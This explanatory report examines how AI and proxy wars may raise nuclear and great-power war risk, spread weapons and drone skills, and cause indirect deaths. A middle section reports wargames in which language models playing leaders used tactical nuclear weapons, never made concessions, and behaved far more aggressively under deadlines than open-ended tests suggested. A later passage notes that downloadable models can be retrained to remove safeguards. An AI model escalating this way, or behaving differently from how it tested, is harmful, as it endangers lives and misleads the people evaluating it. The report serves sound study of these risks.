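The United States and the Soviet Union supported opposing sides in dozens of wars and never went to war with each other. This is the best evidence against the more pessimistic interpretations of the model, but it is weaker than it seems. If there were 50 such wars and each had a 2 per cent chance of becoming a superpower war, the two countries would still have had a 36 per cent chance of avoiding one. At 6 per cent per war, that chance falls below 5 per cent. The record therefore makes large risks per war unlikely, but it is consistent with smaller ones that would be alarming over a century.

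Chinese and American armies fought each other in Korea from late 1950, and Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones. If China counted as a great power in 1950, this was the only great-power war of the Cold War. The war still stayed in Korea. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to carry it into China, and neither superpower publicised the Soviet pilots.

Kempkey and colleagues credit several restraints for this record. Washington and Moscow developed ways of talking to each other over decades of crises, including a hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Leaders had hours or days to decide. Patrons did not fully control the forces they armed, so a rival could blame a client's rash attack on the client alone. Each superpower broadly understood which acts might provoke the other to use nuclear weapons.

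A nuclear power with enough influence over a client state could sometimes stop an escalation that the client had already begun. In October 1973, after Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian army, the Soviet Union threatened to intervene and the United States raised the alert level of its forces to DEFCON 3. Washington then pressed Israel to let supplies through to the Egyptians, and the crisis passed within days.

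AI could weaken these restraints. An autonomous weapon might mistake a great power's ship or advisers for the enemy. When a patron's satellites and software choose a client's targets, a rival has more reason to blame the patron too. Forged video could convince a leader that an attack had happened or that a genuine message was fake. Kempkey and colleagues also worry that machines will fight faster than diplomats can negotiate. But better monitoring could help a government quickly establish that an incident was an accident, and some companies now attach records of origin to images to help viewers spot forgeries.

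On balance, the researchers think it "somewhat likely" that proxy wars will raise the risk of great-power war as AI improves. They stress that such terms describe how confident they are that a factor will rise, not by how much. A factor almost certain to rise by 1 per cent therefore gets a stronger label than one that might double. They took their scale from British intelligence analysts, for whom "likely" means a 55 to 75 per cent chance. "Somewhat likely" isn't on that scale, so readers cannot convert the main finding into a numerical probability. The researchers also assume that smaller states and armed groups will get capable AI, but do not forecast when.

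### Places where a small war could spread

The paper's most worrying current example is the South China Sea, where Chinese vessels have been obstructing Philippine ships near Second Thomas Shoal. The United States has a treaty obligation to defend the Philippines, so a collision that killed Filipino sailors could lead to a demand for American help. The four-step chain is short here because China, a nuclear power, is already a party to the dispute.

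Kempkey and her co-authors also write, wrongly, that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. In 1971 the Soviet Union had a treaty with India, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier towards the Bay of Bengal in support of Pakistan. That year's war between India and Pakistan ended in two weeks without the superpowers fighting. Today China supports Pakistan and the United States is closer to India. This is more dangerous in one respect, because India and Pakistan now have nuclear weapons.

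Small wars can also raise the risk even if none of them spreads. In the researchers' second model, instability from smaller wars multiplies the normal rate of crises between great powers. Wars may break up alliances, make governments suspicious of each other or show rivals what a new weapon can do. For example, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have all learned from the war in Ukraine, and armies elsewhere have moved money into drones.

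Researchers disagree about whether this kind of competition causes wars. Arms races between existing rivals tend to be followed by war more often, but the rivalry may cause both the arms race and the war. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies military technology, argues that AI competition isn't an arms race in the usual sense, because military spending on AI is far below the levels of past arms races. In Ukraine, cheap drones also seem to have made losses in large armoured attacks ruinously high, which should discourage invasions. Kempkey and colleagues call an increase in the risk of great-power war from AI competition plausible but "possibly modest".

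### Warning time and false alarms

A missile launched from Russia reaches the United States in about half an hour, and one launched from a submarine near the coast arrives sooner. Satellites and radars need a few minutes to detect it, and officers need more time to check the warning, so a president might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to fire back. Leaders face this deadline because silo-based missiles stay in known places and an attacker could destroy them before they launch.

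False warnings are common. From 1977 to 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, according to Kempkey and colleagues, who cite a 1986 study. In roughly the same period, officers held more than 20,000 first-stage conferences about possible launches, so they dismissed about 94 per cent of the alerts at that stage. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

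AI could give leaders more time to decide whether an attack is real by sorting sensor data faster, or improve accuracy by recognising the patterns that cause false alarms. It could also shorten that time if governments come to fear fast cyberattacks or autonomous strikes on their command posts. Suppose there are 144 serious false alarms a year, the average for 1977–84, and officers wrongly report one in 10,000 (an invented rate) to the president as a real attack. The president would then receive a false report about once every 70 years. If better software halved the number of alarms but shorter deadlines tripled the officers' error rate, this would happen about once every 46 years. Software that reduces false alarms therefore makes nuclear war by mistake less likely only if governments use the time it saves for checking.

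Automation bias could also make officers check the software's warnings less once it is usually right. They would find a false alarm harder to dismiss from a system that has been right for years than from one that gives three false alarms a week.

Haste in a crisis can also weaken safeguards against unauthorised launch. The political scientist Scott Sagan found that this happened during the Cuban missile crisis, when the US Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles into service at a base in Montana. Only one launch control centre was working and the missiles had no coded locks, so a single crew could physically have fired them without orders.

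### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In 2024, two research teams tested how AI behaves in a crisis by asking language models that are now obsolete to play national leaders. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run simulated countries that could negotiate, trade, arm or attack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with American national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and more sensitive to the wording of the scenario.

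*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed recent study. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

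In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing a nuclear action with one up to three steps higher on this scale. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

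In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield. In 16 games, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, a large strike on the opponent's homeland. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender, but no model chose any of them.

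All-out nuclear war was rarer and occurred in three games. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that the accident rule raised to full war. In this experiment the models mostly treated nuclear weapons as usable but stopped short of all-out war, whereas some press summaries of such experiments portray the models as eager for it.

GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. In open-ended games, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a fixed last turn, it used them every time and won six of eight against other models. Payne suggests that training GPT-5.2 to give answers people approve of made it cautious, and that the prospect of certain defeat overrode this caution. He cannot prove this from outside OpenAI, and he cannot fully separate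 the effect of time pressure because the games with deadlines also had different storylines. But a developer who tested only the open-ended games would have judged the model far more peaceful than it was in games with a deadline.

The rules of the game explain some of the aggression. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated than its opponent, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear fighting destroyed both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. Under these rules, never making concessions was a good strategy. Real leaders answer to voters, generals, allies and their own families, and they know that they could die in a nuclear war.

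The prompts also pushed the models towards risk. One storyline told a model that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that instruction when it explained a nuclear threat. One state's leader had a profile that called him unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. A novelist given the same brief might have written a similar crisis. Payne did not have people play the same game, so nobody knows how much more aggressive the models were than humans under these rules. The 21 games are also too few to estimate how often any outcome would occur.

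An earlier experiment on decisions to invade, *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025), found less willingness to go to war. It used 640 short scenarios that varied the chance of victory, public support, likely deaths and other conditions, and put each to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 100 times. The model rated its willingness to invade from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged about 35 and went above 50 in roughly a fifth of cases. High public support and a good chance of victory each added 23 to 26 points. Harms such as military or civilian deaths each took off about 10 points or less, and civilian deaths had the smallest effect.

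When Chupilkin repeated the test on other models, their average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI released GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini within months of each other, yet their averages differed by more than 30 points. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to how other models will behave, including the newer ones that armies now buy.

As Payne notes, nobody proposes to let language models decide on nuclear strikes. They are more likely to influence a war by giving advice, as Claude did in the American war with Iran. An officer under pressure might ask a similar system what the enemy will do next. In Payne's games, models often described an opponent's dangerous traits correctly but then predicted that the opponent would show restraint. A system that made this error could mislead cautious leaders.

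### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

A country has a secure second strike if it could absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back hard enough to make the attack pointless. Russia, China and the United States rely partly on weapons that are hard to find, mainly submarines and missiles on trucks. If one country could find and destroy all of a rival's hidden weapons, it might threaten that rival without fear of retaliation.

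AI could help find missile trucks and submarines. Analysts have more satellite images, radio intercepts and other data than they can read. Software could sort through this data, and there are plenty of pictures of missile trucks to train it on, since China parades its own through Beijing. To find submarines, software could combine faint signals from thousands of underwater sensors and from robotic vehicles that patrol the sea.

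Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI (80,000 Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, 2026, recorded in November 2025). They argue that submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and searchers must rely on sound, which the ocean distorts and ships drown out. Submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009. Missile crews can move at night or under cloud, hide in tunnels, hang nets over roads and build decoys, none of which requires advanced technology.

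An attacker also has to find all of a rival's submarines or trucks at once. The table shows the chance of doing so, assuming that each search succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of finding each one | All 10 submarines at sea | All 100 missile trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A single submarine that the attacker missed could carry up to 200 warheads. If 5 per cent of warheads survived a strike, China would have about 30 of its roughly 600 left, and Russia would have about 85 of its roughly 1,700 deployed ones. The attacker could not rehearse the strike, so a president would have to launch hundreds of weapons based on an untested prediction.

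The assumption that each submarine would be found independently favours the defender. Submarines of one class sound much alike, so a method that found one might find all of them, and the chance of finding them all would be closer to the chance of finding one. Countries with few nuclear weapons and no submarines on patrol have much less to hide. The Carnegie researchers' argument is strongest for Russia and weaker for a country such as North Korea.

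They consider a cyberattack on command networks the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, because software might get into bunkers that bombs cannot reach. The attack might only delay the response, but that could give the attacker time to hit more launchers. An attacker couldn't test this safely either, and some countries have prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British submarine commanders carry sealed letters of instruction from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead.

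In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), three Los Alamos researchers are less confident that defenders will keep up. They point out that the first submarine of America's new Columbia class will take about eleven years to build and that the class will serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI greatly speeds up research, a rival could find a weakness in one of these weapons long before the United States could replace it. They suggest developing many different ways of striking back, but admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

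Much therefore depends on whether searchers improve faster than hiders adapt. Winter-Levy agrees that fast progress could open dangerous periods of vulnerability, though he thinks armies would also be slow to use a breakthrough. Many of the cheapest countermeasures take only weeks or months, so the Los Alamos concern is more serious for submarines than for trucks that can use nets and decoys.

A country may fear for its nuclear arsenal even when the arsenal is secure. It would see little of the satellites and software tracking its missile trucks, so its generals may assume the worst. They could build more warheads, keep missiles ready to launch at the first warning or let junior commanders fire without orders from the capital. Each step makes retaliation more certain but leaves less room to correct a mistake. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect AI to cause trouble mainly through arms races, riskier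 postures and shorter response times.

A first strike that leaves the enemy with 30 warheads is a terrible outcome for a leader choosing between war and peace, but a leader who already expects an attack may prefer it to waiting for all 600. Fear of an imminent attack is therefore more dangerous than any confidence in a perfect first strike, and a local war with great powers on opposing sides is a likely place for that fear to start.

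### Nuclear arsenals after New START

Treaties used to reduce this uncertainty. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a treaty cap for the first time in more than 50 years.

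President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer and called for a new treaty that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that American officials argued a treaty with Russia alone made no sense while China's arsenal was growing and Russia's battlefield nuclear weapons were not limited. China has more than 600 warheads and could have about 1,000 by 2030. It says the United States and Russia, which each have more than 5,000 including retired warheads, should cut their arsenals first.

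Negotiators discussed informally keeping to the old limits for six months, according to Axios. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov responded that any extension would have to be formal, the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports. In February, Russia and the United States did agree to restore regular contact between their senior military officers, which they had suspended in 2021. Those contacts can help clear up an accident, but they do not limit the number of warheads.

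The arsenals are now limited mostly by each government's own choice and the work involved in expanding. Russia said it would stay within the old warhead limits. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* reports that the US Air Force said it was ready to put more warheads on its 400 Minuteman III missiles, which carry one each. The air force also said it was ready to make all 76 of its B-52 bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons again, up from 46. The bombers need only modest rewiring, but some of the missiles would need new mountings. The navy could also reopen four missile tubes it had closed on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines. In March the air force tested a Minuteman with two unarmed warheads.

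The United States could roughly double its deployed nuclear force without building new warheads, if it had enough missiles and aircraft to carry the ones in storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in early 2026 that the country had about 1,770 deployed warheads and another 1,930 in reserve. (The deployed total exceeds New START's limit of 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.) The federation also found that deployed warheads worldwide had risen by 108 in a year, to about 4,000. That increase came before New START expired, so the expiry can't have caused it.

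Missile defence gives the United States, Russia and China another reason to build more weapons. Gulf Today (2026) reported that in May, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, said Trump's planned shield of ground- and space-based interceptors threatened strategic stability. Decoys and extra warheads cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them, so a country that fears the shield can overwhelm it by building more of them. The United States might then face a larger attack than it would have without the shield.

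Trump also raised a three-way cap on warheads with Xi in May and said he had received a positive response, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). Talks to replace New START still had not begun in late September, when Peskov said they should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

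Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi proposed a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis. Their statement set no date for the talks and did not mention cutting arsenals, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. The 1985 statement came two years before the first treaty to abolish a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, but by then negotiators from both countries had been meeting for years.

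## How weapons and skills spread out of war zones

A war that follows a state's collapse can affect other countries even if no great power joins in. Smugglers carry off the fallen government's weapons, people who learned to fight there take their skills elsewhere, and foreign patrons build supply lines that later wars can use. Libya after 2011 is the best documented case of looted weapons, and the country has since become a supply route for the war in Sudan. Mexico's drug cartels are the usual example of skills spreading, although the timing of their drone attacks doesn't fit that explanation well.

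### Libya's arsenals

Muammar Gaddafi had built arms depots all over Libya, probably to arm the population if the country were invaded. When civil war began in February 2011, his government held between 400,000 and a million firearms, while few civilians had any, according to *Brothers Came Back with Weapons* (Marsh 2017). Opposition fighters took over many of the depots during the war.

Some of these weapons helped start another war. Hundreds of fighters from the Tuareg, a people who live across the Sahara, drove from Libya to northern Mali with mortars, anti-tank weapons and heavy machine guns that few people there had owned before. They joined local separatists in a rebellion in January 2012, and within three months the government had lost much of the north. Mali's foreign minister said the army had suddenly found itself "face to face with a thousand men, heavily armed".

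Weapons looted from Libyan depots did more to start the war in Mali than to sustain it. After France intervened in 2013, UN inspectors examined several tons of captured arms and found that the rebels had taken most of them from the Malian army. The rebels used weapons from each base they overran to attack the next. By 2014 smugglers were also taking arms out of Mali.

The Security Council set up the UN Panel of Experts on Libya in 2011 to monitor an arms embargo on the country. The panel's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2014) lists leads on weapons transfers from Libya to 14 countries by land, sea and air. A lead is much weaker than a proven transfer. To prove a transfer, the experts asked manufacturing countries to check serial numbers against their export records. Russia confirmed that it had delivered two rifles, later found in Mali, to Libya between 2005 and 2008, and Belgium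 traced a machine gun that Libya had ordered in 1974. Proof was rare partly because Algeria, Chad, Egypt and Nigeria did not let the panel inspect weapons they had seized.

The effect of the Libyan weapons depended on what fighters could already get elsewhere. The table summarises Marsh's findings.

| Destination | What arrived from Libya | Effect on the fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Mali | Heavy machine guns, mortars, anti-tank weapons | Rebels gained weapons they had lacked |
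| Sinai, in Egypt | Heavy machine guns, rockets and missiles | Insurgents could sometimes outgun the army |
| Gaza | Rifles, rockets and missiles, in unknown quantities | Little change, because Hamas already had such weapons |
| Syria | Mostly ammunition | Rebels had more to fire but few new kinds of weapon |
| Nigeria | Unverified reports of arms for the jihadist group Boko Haram | Probably small, because the group had captured large stocks from Nigeria's own forces |

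Marsh relied on fieldwork by other researchers and on press reports of 75 seized caches, and governments choose which seizures to publicise. Officials worried most about portable anti-aircraft missiles, which one person can fire at an airliner. Libya had imported about 18,000 over the years. UN panels confirmed only 64 Libyan missiles or parts abroad between 2011 and 2014, most of them components that would not work alone. International teams collected about 5,000 missiles and parts inside Libya.

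The panel expected in 2014 that Libya would remain a major source of illicit weapons, but Marsh concludes that the flow had peaked in 2012 and 2013. French troops intercepted convoys in the Sahara, and Egypt flooded smuggling tunnels into Gaza. Renewed fighting in Libya from 2014 also increased demand for guns there. By 2016 a Kalashnikov cost about $1,300 in Libya, which suggests the country had few guns to spare.

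### Libya as a supply route

Looted depots run out, but foreign patrons can keep sending weapons for years. According to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026), the panel found that Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Turkey had breached the arms embargo on Libya between October 2024 and February 2026.

Some of the traffic now crosses Libya on its way to Sudan. A battalion in the forces of General Khalifa Haftar, who controls eastern and southern Libya, helped move weapons, fuel and Colombian recruits to the RSF, according to Associated Press' *Libya fueled war in Sudan with Colombian mercenaries and equipment* (2026). The RSF had a rear base about 75 kilometres from the Libyan town of Kufra. A separate UN investigation found that the RSF's suppliers also used Chad and the port of Bosaso in Somalia, according to Libya Security Monitor's *UN report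 mentions Libya as one of the transit and logistical hubs* (2026). Libya's state collapsed in 2011 and Somalia's in 1991, and neither national government controls the places that the suppliers used. A state's collapse can therefore help supply wars elsewhere long after its own arsenals are empty.

The Colombians who flew drones and trained fighters for the RSF brought skills as well as manpower. Using location data from 50 phones and other devices that the Colombians carried, researchers at the Conflict Insights Group traced them to El Fasher during its capture and to a military training facility in Abu Dhabi, according to Africanews' *Libya, UAE fuelled Sudan war with Colombian mercenaries, reports find* (2026). The United Arab Emirates denies supporting the RSF.

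Outside help matters less where local fighters have already taught themselves. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which led the overthrow of Assad in 2024. Kempkey and colleagues note that this aid seems to have played only a modest role and the group had been making its own drones since 2019. Armies also learn from captured weapons. The United States developed its LUCAS drone by copying an Iranian Shahed, and Iran could do the same with American drones and pass the improvements to its allies.

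### Drones and the Mexican cartels

Mexico's defence ministry recorded 5 drone attacks by criminal groups in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in roughly the first half of 2023, according to a press report in the files of the lower house of Mexico's Congress (Cámara de Diputados, 2023).

Drone attacks in Mexico grew fastest before anyone could have learned to carry them out in Ukraine's foreign units. They had already risen from 5 a year to 107 by the time Ukraine created its International Legion for foreign volunteers, after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The first prominent reports of cartel members joining the Legion for drone training date from July 2025. The cartels seem to have taught themselves, using large commercial drones and homemade bomb-release mechanisms. In 2023 the authorities found a workshop that made metal bomb casings, according to ABC News' *Mexican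 army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed*.

Counts of these attacks differ widely. A research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha documented 221 incidents with armed drones in Mexico from 2021 to 2025, according to DroneXL (2026), whereas the ministry had counted 600 by mid-2023. The centre may have included only incidents for which it found a separate public record. CBS News (2023) noted that even the ministry's figure may be too low, since residents of Michoacán, one of the worst-hit states, told reporters that the attacks came almost daily.

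Cartels had clearly learned to launch drones, but only 27 of the 221 incidents killed anyone, with 77 deaths in all. That is about one death for every three attacks, compared with about five deaths per drone strike in Sudan in 2025. The Mexican army was still finding far more roadside bombs than drone bombs in 2024, according to Fox News' *Cartels using drones to smuggle drugs across border, former DEA official warns*.

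Drone pilots in Ukraine learn to handle explosives and get past jammers. American and Mexican officials told The Washington Post that cartels were using money and threats to recruit Colombians who had fought there, according to Infobae's *Los cárteles mexicanos quieren drones de guerra* (2026). One official said that cartels also sent their own men to the war for about a year and threatened their families to make sure they returned. Mexican intelligence documents describe drones with six or eight rotors that can lift more than 68 kilograms.

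The officials were anonymous, and Ukraine says it checks volunteers' backgrounds. A Ukrainian recruitment official told the Financial Times that Ukraine had identified people with links to organised crime and sent them home, according to Gokmen (2026), in *Colombian cartels seek drone warfare expertise in Ukraine*. Still, the evidence has become stronger. Many people dismissed the idea as fringe in late 2025, but Henry Ziemer, who studies Latin American crime at CSIS, now sees a "real recruitment channel", according to N1's *Meksički karteli uče ratovati Ukrajini*. So far the evidence is of recruitment, and there is little to show how many attacks in Mexico the returning fighters have carried out or improved.

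Colombia fits the theory better. Its defence ministry counted no drone strikes by armed groups in 2023 and 333 in 2025. By then, Colombians had been fighting in Ukraine for some time. But anyone could also watch thousands of FPV drone attacks online, so the timing doesn't show that returning fighters caused the rise.

### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey and her co-authors use the cartels as evidence in a broader argument that smaller wars increase the risk of catastrophic terrorism. They calculate the risk as:

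Expected harm = attempts × success rate × severity

"Attempts" means how often armed groups try to carry out a catastrophic attack, and "severity" means the harm done when one succeeds. The ratings in the table are judgements of how likely each factor is to rise as AI improves. They use the British intelligence scale, on which "unlikely" means 25 to 35 per cent, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "likely" 55 to 75 and "highly likely" 80 to 90.

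| Source of added risk | Attempts | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and weapons from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with planning | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

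War-zone skills might be expected to raise the success rate of attacks more than the number of attempts, because training helps people carry out an attack but doesn't give them a reason to try. Research on foreign fighters gives this some support. At most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad later joined a plot at home, but plots that included such veterans were more likely to kill. The cartel figures, which count all attacks, successful or not, suggest that attempts can rise too. They increased more than fiftyfold in three years. People who find that a method works may use it more often, so the number of attempts and the success rate are probably not independent.

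These ratings leave out the size of each rise, which matters a great deal for terrorism. Suppose armed groups make 20 attempts in a decade, 5 per cent succeed and each success kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths. Doubling the success rate would add another 1,000, while a weapon that kills 20 times as many people would add 19,000. Kempkey and colleagues never rate a rise in severity as more likely than a "realistic possibility", but it could matter far more than the other factors.

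Many armed groups also have reasons not to try to cause a catastrophe. They depend on local people for recruits, money and shelter, and they would lose all three by massacring those people. This restraint is weakest in small cells that don't depend on a local community.

### Downloadable AI

The developer of a closed AI model runs it on its own computers, and can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone can copy a downloadable model and run it privately. The developer cannot recall the copies, and users can retrain them to remove their safeguards. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by months, so safeguards on closed models mostly just delay access to dangerous abilities, unless developers of downloadable models also withhold those abilities.

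Unlike a manual, an AI model can answer follow-up questions and help when something goes wrong. A human mentor can do the same, but might report a planned attack. In 2015 Grégoire Moutaux, a French far-right extremist, asked a Ukrainian soldier to sell him rifles, rocket launchers and explosives. The soldier told Ukraine's security service, which arrested Moutaux in 2016 before he could carry out any of the 15 attacks he had planned. A chatbot would not have reported him, though he would still have needed someone to sell him the weapons.

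Bomb-making manuals have circulated freely for decades without causing a surge of sophisticated attacks, because plotters still have to obtain materials, build something that works and deliver it unnoticed. Attackers and plotters used AI in several cases in 2025, but David Wells, a researcher cited by Kempkey and colleagues, found no public case up to September of that year in which AI gave terrorists an ability they could not easily have got elsewhere. Models have improved greatly since then, and a successful plotter may leave no record of using one. Cyberattacks do not face the same physical barriers, since software can do most of the work.

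AI could replace some of the drone skills that armed groups now have to learn in a war zone. If these groups get the software that already flies the last part of an attack for Ukrainian crews, they will have less need to recruit veterans of the war in Ukraine. So far, though, Kempkey and colleagues find that only human skill has spread.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Biological and chemical weapons could make conflicts more severe than any other weapons that spread, but armed groups have rarely managed to use them on a large scale. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, its own laboratories and trained scientists. Its attempts at biological attacks failed, and its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people. ISIS controlled the Iraqi city of Mosul, with its university and industry, for three years. It used crude chemical weapons repeatedly, but killed far more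 people with guns and bombs.

Concern has grown in official and laboratory assessments that AI could give people the knowledge to make weapons. A RAND Corporation test published in January 2024 found that language models gave people no statistically significant help in planning a biological attack. In December 2025, two other RAND researchers concluded that newer models could guide users through technical steps of developing a biological weapon. The studies used different methods, so comparing them does not directly show how much the models improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote for governments, notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. Anthropic and OpenAI were among these companies.

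None of these findings shows that a novice could produce and use such a weapon. Laboratory work takes practical skill that is hard to put into words, and an attacker still needs equipment, materials and somewhere to work undetected. Software that troubleshoots failed experiments or runs laboratory robots could reduce the need for that skill. The US Department of Homeland Security judged in 2024 that novel agents would still require experts at most stages, at least in the near term.

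State collapse could remove some of the remaining barriers, because an armed group might inherit a government's laboratories, stocks or scientists. The US National Academies concluded in 2024 that terrorists could not carry out a nuclear attack unless a state helped them, lost control of its materials or failed. Other governments can reduce this danger if they can still reach the stocks. In 2016, while rival governments were competing for control of Libya, an international operation shipped the country's last chemical-weapons ingredients to Germany for destruction.

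### How long small groups keep their advantage

Cheap drones and downloadable software help a weak group most when its enemy is unprepared for them. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, resistance fighters dropped bombs from modified commercial drones on soldiers who had little defence against them, and in late 2023 rebel armies overran scores of military posts. The army then bought its own drones and jammers, mainly from abroad, and in 2025 it retook several towns, including Kyaukme. Conscription and Chinese pressure on the rebels also helped the army recover.

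Governments in the Americas are adapting too. Lasers brought down 11 cartel-linked drones between 24 August and 4 September 2026, according to Infobae. Colombia is spending $1.6 billion on drone defences after 264 attacks that killed 15 soldiers, according to Ynet's *Colombian cartels send recruits to Ukraine to master killer drones* (2026). The defence ministry's count is 333 attacks, perhaps because it covers a different period or type of attack. The programme costs about $6 million per attack on Ynet's count, and a government that could no longer collect taxes could not pay for it.

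A state that relies on outsiders can also lose the advantage again. French troops helped Mali recover its northern towns in 2013 and cut the flow of Libyan arms, but they left in 2022, and by late 2025 jihadists were blockading fuel supplies to the capital, Bamako. A government's recovery does not necessarily protect civilians either. Myanmar's army has used its new drones and its aircraft to bomb villages in resistance-held areas.

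## Deaths from hunger, disease and failed infrastructure

Indirect deaths, from causes such as hunger, infection and untreated illness, vastly outnumbered direct ones in the Democratic Republic of Congo but added little to the toll in Kosovo. Drones that reach power stations far from the front, and software that breaks into the stations' control systems, give attackers new ways to cause indirect deaths.

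### From a power station to a cholera ward

On 14 May 2025 drones hit three power stations in Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum, and large parts of the capital lost electricity, according to Sudan Tribune's *Drone strikes hit Omdurman power plants, trigger Khartoum blackouts* (2025). The government blamed the RSF. MSF's medical coordinator in Khartoum said that without power, water stations could no longer pump and clean water from the Nile. Residents turned to shallow wells or drank straight from the river, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan reports surge in cholera cases amid Khartoum water crisis* (2025).

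Cholera spreads through water that contains infected faeces, and it can kill by dehydration within hours. Reported cases in Khartoum State rose from 90 to 815 a day between 15 and 25 May, according to UNICEF's *Over 1 million children at risk as cholera spreads in Sudan’s Khartoum* (2025).

Fewer than 1 per cent of cholera patients die if they get clean water with salts and sugar early, or a drip if they are very ill. In Khartoum State, about 185 of the 7,700 people with reported cases since January had died, or 2.4 per cent. After the strikes, the health ministry reported more than 2,700 infections and 172 deaths (Al-Monitor, 2025), a death rate of over 6 per cent. Mild cases often go unreported, so the true rates were lower. Still, the fighting had damaged many clinics and driven out their staff, and the clinics still open needed fuel for generators.

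Hunger made the disease deadlier. About 307,000 children in the state were acutely malnourished, and a child without reserves of fat and muscle is less likely to survive severe diarrhoea. Power cuts also stop flour mills, irrigation pumps and cold stores, so a long blackout can make food scarcer.

The drones did not start the outbreak, which Sudan had declared in August 2024. Thousands of suspected cases had appeared in Khartoum since mid-April 2025, during a month of repeated attacks on power plants. More than 34,000 people had also returned there that year, mostly to damaged homes with little water or sanitation. The blackout probably made an already bad outbreak much worse. Aid workers could keep power cuts from shutting off water quite cheaply. UNICEF supplied one large generator to keep a water plant running for over a million people.

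### How researchers estimate indirect deaths

A doctor can see that a patient died of cholera but not whether the patient would have caught it in peacetime. Researchers therefore usually estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would have expected without the war:

Excess deaths = (wartime death rate − expected death rate) × population × time

To find the wartime death rate, interviewers visit randomly chosen households and ask who has lived there since a certain date, who has died and how. The expected rate, or baseline, is much harder to establish because nobody can observe the same country without the war. Deaths above the baseline are excess deaths, and subtracting the violent ones leaves the indirect deaths.

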